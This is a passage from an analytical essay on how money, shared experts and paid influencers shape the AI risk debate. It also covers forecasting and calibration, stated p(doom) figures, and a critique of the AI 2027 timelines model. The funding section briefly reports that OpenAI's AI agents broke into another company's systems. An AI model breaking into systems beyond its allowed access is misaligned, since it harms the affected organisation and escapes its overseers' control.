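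Some of the money depends on the success of the companies the warnings are about. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. He also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings method.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, infers that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Berger's figure covers all American philanthropy, and only part of it would go to work on AI, but one case already shows this dependence. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company,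 Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Critics disagree about which way such ties would push people. Sacks thinks the money has produced unjustified fear. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, instead fears that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies to stand up to them. A donor who owns Anthropic shares would probably lose money if governments halted AI development, so groups that depend on such donors are speaking against their donors' financial interest when they call for a halt. The shares are a better reason to doubt the same groups if they judge Anthropic to be safer than its rivals.

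International bodies face similar questions. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports for Byline Times that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts. When the panel agrees with a group that has the same backers, that agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups, though the ties don't show that anyone changed a finding.

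Several institutions can also share one expert. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and he helps to lead LawZero, a research organisation. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that pays for a LawZero project he leads. In 2025 the government also planned to give Mila, the institute he founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because he chaired the report. Kahl objects that each role may be properly governed without anyone checking how they fit together. Many other people work on the UN panel and the report, so these reflect more than Bengio's views, but the same warning from the panel, the report and LawZero does not come from three independent sources.

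### Money behind the attacks on AI safety

Opponents of AI regulation have wealthy backers too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. It spent $8.2 million of this opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

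Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and donors had by then spent $48 million on the same elections. Anthropic backs Public First, one of the groups on that side. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Curi that he began donating because politicians might otherwise be afraid to speak about AI. If he is right, money can distort what the public hears by scaring people out of speaking as well as by paying them to speak.

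In September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and posted a warning that got more than 170 million views. Attacks on AI safety advocates soon followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as the claim that effective altruism is a doomer cult. He found that the most active accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other political groups with industry links, and the White House. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think fears about AI are industry hype.

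Johnston searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, so readers cannot tell from his collection what share of critics have industry links. The attacks rose sharply after Coxon resigned, but independent critics would also have reacted to such big news at the same time. Johnston writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies, so readers should ask who funds it as well. He concedes that well-funded AI safety groups deserve scepticism too.

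Evidence of payment is stronger in a later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share articles. Most of the articles favoured the AI industry, and only three urged caution about AI. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms promise influencers a fee for each click or sign-up. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, so a reader who saw ten influencers share the same article could easily have mistaken the posts for ten separate recommendations.

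The correlation can even reach 1. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang* traces thousands of posts supporting the AI chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive to one foreign influence network, so the posts amount to a single voice. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described a news site whose articles attacked critics of the AI industry. A supposed reporter had emailed one of those critics for comment, but nobody could find any trace of the reporter. The investigation linked the site to a political consulting firm that works for the industry's super PAC.

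Lists of donations leave out the largest payments in this debate, the salaries and shares that AI companies give their own staff. Employees who say the technology is under control have an obvious financial interest in that claim, but those who warn that it is not, including many who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, may be risking some of their income.

### Replies to the charge of bias

People on both sides often answer that their beliefs came before their funding, which is frequently true. Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about AI long before large foundations paid for such work, and many engineers join AI companies because they already think the technology will do good. This is a fair answer to an accusation of bribery, but Morganroth could have given the same answer.

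Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and a foundation pays 50 of them to write about it full time. If 5 percent of the 900 who aren't worried speak up in their spare time, the public will hear from 50 worried researchers and 45 unworried ones. All 95 are sincere, but a tenth of the field sounds like slightly more than half of it. A company could create the opposite impression by paying the unworried ones. How much the funding misleads the public depends on how the funder chooses whom to pay. A foundation that chose people for how accurate their past forecasts were, whatever their opinions, would make what the public hears more accurate.

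Another reply is that a claim's origin cannot refute it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials have attacked effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI. Even if every advocate had the same donor, AI could still be dangerous. The donor's identity affects only how much to trust the experts' word, not evidence that others can check, such as a mathematical proof or an experiment that a rival laboratory has repeated.

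The effective number of voices shows how large this discount should be. If a listener starts with a 20 percent credence in a claim and one expert's endorsement doubles the odds, twenty independent endorsements would make the claim almost certain. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same twenty endorsements multiply the odds by about 3.7 and raise the credence to 48 percent. Even if all twenty experts are repeating one person, the credence should rise to 33 percent. Learning that the experts share a funding source can remove most of the support they seemed to give, but it is not in itself a reason to think the claim less likely than before anyone endorsed it. Sacks would need other evidence to show that the fears are mistaken.

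Defenders also point out that some funded work contradicts its funder. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests its ratings are not simply favorable. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Coefficient Giving supports, has published forecasts of AI catastrophe well below those of many people who warn about it. Researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger of the heart drugs.

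Such cases are good evidence that a funder does not control every result, but we cannot tell from a few cases how often funders influence results. The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites are a better test because they compare research with different sponsors. Company-sponsored studies sometimes reached unfavourable conclusions, but far less often than studies with non-profit sponsors. In the same way, an outsider could check whether AI researchers with a particular funder give higher or lower estimates of risk than similar researchers without it. A difference might come from who gets funded rather than from the funder's influence, but in either case the funded researchers would be a poor sample of the field.

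### What organisations would have to disclose

Naming donors is not enough. Tech Policy Press notes that the UN panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and argues that the panel should explain how it manages donors' influence and members' interests. The commentary on SaferAI makes a similar complaint. An investor in a drug company who funded an institute that evaluated one of the company's drugs would have to disclose the conflict, but no regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety.

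| Disclosure | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Each donor's share of the budget | How much the organisation would lose by displeasing one donor |
| Shares in AI companies that staff and donors own | Which conclusions would make them richer or poorer |
| How the funder chose among applicants, and whom it rejected | Whether it selected people for their opinions or methods |
| A public list of funded studies, made before the results are known | Whether unwelcome results went unpublished |
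| Every paid and advisory post that an expert holds | Whether several institutions depend on the same person |
| Dated forecasts and their outcomes | How often the experts have been wrong in the same direction |

With such information, an outsider could roughly estimate how many independent voices a set of groups represents. Suppose ten groups all warn of a danger, or all dismiss it, and six of them have the same main funder. Those six account for 15 of the 45 pairs among the ten groups. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 in those pairs and 0.2 in the other 30, the average correlation is 0.33, and the ten groups are equivalent to 2.5 independent voices.

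If all ten groups had separate funders and every pair had a correlation of 0.2, they would still count as only 3.6 independent groups. In this example, more of the loss comes from other things the groups share, such as reading the same papers and going to the same conferences, than from the shared funder. The correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 are guesses, and people who distrust a group will tend to guess high. Only the last disclosure in the table, a record of dated forecasts, would let an outsider measure the correlation directly, and only for questions already settled.

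## Stated probabilities of catastrophe

A record of dated forecasts can also show whether one person's probabilities are reliable. A single forecast rarely can, since a dry day doesn't prove that a 70 percent chance of rain was wrong. The better test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it takes many forecasts on resolvable questions, which are worded so that people who disagree now can later agree on the answer.

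In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that four people forecast the same ten events and that seven of the events happen:

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every event | 0.27 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
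| 70% for every event | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that happen, 20% for the other three | 0.02 |

The overconfident forecaster scores worse than someone who says 50 percent every time. Someone who says 70 percent every time is perfectly calibrated if 70 percent of the events happen, but a forecaster who can distinguish the likely events from the unlikely ones scores far better.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The choice of p affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

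### Dembski's bound

A number can look rigorous without any such record behind it. William Dembski, the mathematician who defended the Discovery Institute's petition, proposed a limit to what chance can explain in *The Design Inference* (1998). If an event matches an independent pattern and has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, he argued, people should rule out chance. He built the limit from three figures:

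- The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ elementary particles.
- A particle can change its state at most about 10⁴⁵ times a second.
- The universe will have existed for less than 10²⁵ seconds, which is more than 20 million times its present age.

Multiplying these gives 10¹⁵⁰, the largest number of events that could ever have taken place. This limit errs in favor of chance as an explanation, and the main objections are to the probability that Dembski compared with it.

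In *No Free Lunch* (2002), he applied the limit to the bacterial flagellum, a whip-like tail that later featured in the Dover trial. He assumed that it needs 250 protein molecules and that a cell draws each one at random from 4,289 kinds, about 500 of which would work. The chance of 250 suitable draws is (500 ÷ 4,289)²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10²³³.

The physicist Howard Van Till and other critics replied that no biologist thinks a flagellum came together in this way. Dembski did not compute the relevant probability, which is that mutation and natural selection would produce one from earlier structures. He relied instead on Michael Behe's argument that such a system could not evolve in steps. Keeping partial results can make an outcome much easier to reach. The chance of rolling 100 sixes at once is about 1 in 10⁷⁸, but someone who keeps every six and rerolls the other dice will have 100 sixes after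 about 29 rounds on average. Whether evolution could preserve the partial stages of a flagellum is a biological question that the size of the universe does not help to answer.

### How audiences react to precise numbers

Precision seems to impress people. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers audience members' estimates, such as $60 or $63, and asked whom they wanted as advisers in later rounds. The volunteers clearly preferred people who gave more precise figures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, which adds that a shrewd charlatan could exploit this. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered study of 195 people, who also tended to follow advice more closely when it was more precise, apparently because they thought it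 was better.

In a study of opening offers for things like houses, jewellery and cars, Loschelder and colleagues (2016) found that more precise offers had more influence on amateurs, but that with experts precision helped only up to a point and then backfired. The experts took an overly exact figure as a sign of incompetence unless the other side gave reasons for it. Thinking style may also affect how people judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers tend to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seems to justify it, while less reflective thinkers see it as a sign of expertise.

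Audiences also find forecasters less credible once they learn that a forecast was wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. Advisers whose forecast pointed the right way got an average credibility rating of 6.97, compared with 3.92 for those whose forecast pointed the wrong way. An adviser who had given a rise "about a 20% chance" kept more credibility when the stock rose than one who had called a rise unlikely, but got less credit when it did not rise. For forecasts that a rise was likely, it made no difference whether the adviser used words or numbers.

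The participants judged each adviser on one outcome, which is a poor test. A perfectly calibrated adviser who gives many stocks a 20 percent chance will look wrong about one time in five. But confidence can also count against a source. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. Oppenheimer cited research of this kind in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* when he advised people to be accurate as well as precise. Audiences can correct their first impression this way only if they learn the outcome.

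### What people mean by p(doom)

P(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, began as an inside joke in online rationalist circles, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that criticises the term. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list figures from above 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky to below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, taken from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. They write that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction this century, but their formula also includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without control of their future.

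The people on such lists were often answering different questions:

| Source | Figure | Event | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Everyone dies | If someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
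| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | AI wipes out humanity | None |

Christiano gave both of his figures, 20 percent and 46 percent, in the same 2023 post, so a journalist could truthfully report either as his p(doom). Growiec and Prettner list Hinton at 50 percent, while the Cosmos Institute's essay lists him at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50 percent, but that he lowers it to allow for colleagues who are less worried.

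Superforecasters are people selected for high measured accuracy on short-range questions. Those in the table took part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave them a measurable event and a firm date. Most public figures on both sides choose their own event and date or don't specify them. Andreessen's zero is the most extreme number in the table because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence could change the mind of someone who truly held it.

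### Waiting for the evidence

Even if people agreed on a definition, they would need a very long time to settle the disagreement by experience. Suppose one person gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each decade and another gives it 1 percent. If a decade passes without one, the odds in favour of the higher estimate fall by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the higher one a 48 percent chance. At that rate, the odds would take about 24 decades without a catastrophe to fall tenfold. A catastrophe, which possibly nobody would survive, would immediately shift the odds tenfold toward the higher estimate.

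Higher estimates with near dates are easier to test. If someone had given a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within the decade, an uneventful decade would shift the odds against them by a factor of about 10 relative to the 1 percent forecaster. Such a forecast puts a reputation at risk in a way that an undated 20 percent estimate does not. A quiet decade also gives little support to people who dismiss the risk, because it is almost equally likely under either of the lower estimates.

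The two sides could learn more from nearer events they disagree about. Suppose the worried forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that an AI system will cause some specified kind of damage within three years, and the other gives 5 percent. If the damage does not happen, the odds that the worried forecaster is right rather than the other are multiplied by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63. Five independent questions like this, all with the same result, would shift the odds as much as 24 quiet decades. But it is hard to find questions that both sides accept as relevant. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes.

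A good forecasting record on other subjects is only limited help in judging someone's stated probability of catastrophe. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

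Scores are also a poor way to identify people who overstate tiny risks. Under Brier's rule, stating 1 percent for an event with a one-in-a-million chance worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never states less than 1 percent. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better Brier score.

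That figure depends on their assumption that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred tests the difference. Asking only about rare events, such as whether particular dams will fail this year, would expose the exaggeration much sooner. If 300 independent events each had a 1 percent chance, the chance that none happened would be only 5 percent. An outsider can therefore check whether someone habitually inflates small risks, though a forecaster who is good at judging dams may still be wrong about AI.

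### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published research in which the wording of a question greatly changed the probabilities people gave for human extinction. When it asked a sample of college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

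The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which change had the effect. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, while the mention of lightning may have pulled their answers down. The respondents were also members of the public, who had probably never thought of a number before. Experts with settled views might be more consistent, but wording affects them too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every forecasting question. The survey team averaged the two sets of answers.

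Grace and colleagues also asked experts when AI would fully automate human labour, and the answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for outperforming people at every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be much closer together. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* infers that the experts were not thinking carefully. Some may have had a reason for the gap, such as believing that a job is more than a list of tasks. Still, a reader who saw only the 2047 date would get a very different idea of expert opinion from one who saw only the 2116 date.

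A mistake in reporting can have a similar effect. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts who regularly forecast the progress of AI. For one question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

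The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two are not the same. Imagine an expert who thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. This expert expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90 percent if progress really is rapid and 20 percent if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.36

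The actual question was different again, because it asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panellists will choose it gives the same answer as someone who is 99 percent sure. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be certain what the 23 percent measures.

The institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a sensible reason for asking this odd question, which is that people in 2030 can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts even if they disagree about which scenario came true. It also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this. He suggested asking experts directly for the probability and adding separate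 questions that can be scored.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar extinctions. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, even after months of discussion, and the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation.

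They also make a political argument. A government that restricts what people do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and an unexplained number is not one. Extinction is so bad that officials who multiply its harm by even a 1 percent probability could conclude that they should stop AI development altogether. As an example of how badly the numbers communicate, they cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

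Khan's remark also supports defenders of stated probabilities, who say that words hide disagreement. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she saw about a one in seven chance of disaster. A word like "negligible" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in a million to another.

Defenders add that people who publish numbers stake their reputations on them, and that others can watch the numbers change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question was certain to have a clear answer by the end of 2022. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100 will probably never face a similar test, so the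 reputation argument is much weaker for p(doom).

The two sides also disagree about bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and partly because stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The financial interests of AI companies favor lower estimates, and Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that forecasters on Metaculus can safely predict survival, since their points won't matter if everyone is dead. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set this aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

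They are less cautious about their own forecast that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. This forecast is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, and omitting the number does not make it more reliable.

A stated p(doom) is therefore reasonable evidence of what someone believes but poor evidence of the size of the risk. Governments can often act without settling on a figure. The Cosmos Institute points out that governments fund pandemic preparations without agreeing on how likely the next pandemic is, and it recommends cheap, reversible measures and clear thresholds for doing more. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. They also support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment, because forecasters can build a track record on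 them.

### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you would estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance and would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

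For AI, he would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1. These are certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N). He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. The groups did not provide the three parts, so the values for them here are Lohn's illustration:

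| | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

With these values, both groups see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn doubts that the real groups thought this way, since they also gave different positive arguments, but a single probability from each group could not have shown whether they did.

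The method also shows that a combined estimate depends heavily on what the experts mean by their numbers. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, meaning that neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, a standard method of combining them (Dempster's rule) gives a Belief of 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the same rule gives about 4 percent. Lohn uses a different method for experts who have read the same articles.

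He concedes that the rules for combining experts can give paradoxical results, and that experts who state a Belief are still trying to quantify the unknowable. They may even be less accurate, because they have had less practice with Beliefs than with probabilities. The new figures are also no harder to imitate, since anyone can invent three numbers as easily as one. He advises policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. An expert could answer these questions in words, and would have to describe evidence that other people can examine.

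## Quantitative models of the distant future

Unlike a bare probability, a mathematical model can let readers see which assumptions produced the answer and try changing them. Few readers do this, and some are impressed just because the mathematics is there. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He had added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, where it made no sense. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, though he did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

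A model constrains its conclusion if different data would have led the modellers to a different answer. If they could have reached the same answer whatever the data showed, the model only decorates it. Four checks help to tell which is the case:

- Change the data and see whether the output moves.
- Compare the computer code with the published description.
- Find out whether the modellers tried other curves that fit the same data.
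- Look for predictions that came true or failed after publication.

### The Bible code and the cost of carbon

In a 1994 paper in the journal *Statistical Science*, Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg searched the Hebrew text of Genesis for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals, such as every tenth letter. They reported that the names of famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, appeared unusually close to the dates of their birth or death. They calculated the odds of this happening by chance as about 1 in 60,000.

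Brendan McKay and three colleagues explained the result in the same journal in 1999. Hebrew writers refer to a rabbi by various names and titles, so someone had to choose which ones to include. With a slightly different selection, McKay's team got a similar result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. The original calculation was impressive only to readers who did not know how much freedom its authors had in choosing the names.

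The economist Robert Pindyck found a similar freedom in the models economists use to price the damage from carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he wrote that they give a false impression of knowledge and precision. Modellers must choose a discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. At 1 percent a year, a trillion dollars of damage a century from now counts as $370 billion. At 4 percent, it counts as $20 billion. Modellers must also choose a formula for the harm from extreme warming, and Pindyck found neither theory nor data behind the formulas they used. He still supported a carbon tax, mainly because of the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought the models were no help in assessing.

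### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

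*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of several research supplements to the story, estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as an AI system that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is efficient enough that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5 percent of its computing power.

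Their simpler method extends a trend that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had measured. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which tasks AI systems can complete. A system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The main inputs were:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
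| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that every doubling takes the same time | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |

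A computer program ran the forecast many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from a range around these values. In the simulation, progress also sped up as AI systems began to help with research. The median arrival date was in 2027 for both forecasters, with an 80 percent range of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

A second, more complicated method estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench, then added time for other skills, such as working with large codebases. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a team of professional forecasters. After allowing for factors outside the models, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033. All three final medians were later than 2027, which a reader who remembered only the title would not have known.

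### Infinity in 45 months

Growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last is called superexponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 percent less, the time for n doublings is:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for all future doublings never exceeds 10T, ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula does not include the starting level.

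The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, using a working year of 2,000 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 44.6 months |
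| Any | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, this difference would delay the forecast by 28 months. The superexponential curve reduces the delay to about 8 months, so the forecast date reflects little of their large disagreement about the requirement.

The 10 percent figure matters far more. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, infinity would be 90 months away, and at 20 percent it would be 22.5 months away. Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect some acceleration, such as METR's finding that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019. They did not explain why they chose 10 percent, and the original simulation used it in every superexponential run.

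### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, checked the program line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He had planned to wait for the predictions to fail, but changed his mind as the scenario kept spreading. He accepted that a curve that eventually reaches infinity may still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but he wanted strong evidence for such an unusual curve and found little.

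He ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. Once the program had added the speed-up from AI research, the superexponential curve did not match METR's historical data. The speed-up also looked wrong. It implied that AI progress was more than 60 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress, one part of AI progress, by only 3 to 30 percent.

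The code also differed from the description. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would master the tasks, but the program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but he withdrew the word when he noticed that a table in the write-up listed the dates. He still thought most readers would assume that the forecast was based on the fitted curve.

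A graph on the *AI 2027* website was more misleading. It showed a superexponential curve rising through METR's data, and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, called a version of the graph the scenario's prediction. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. The caption also gave the wrong figure for how much easier each doubling gets, 15 percent instead of 10.

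METR had only 11 data points, so many other curves would fit. To show this, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, which matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, and gave a plausible reason for each, based on which data to trust. Five reached Jurkovic's requirement at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, and the sixth levelled off without ever reaching it.

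### The authors' reply

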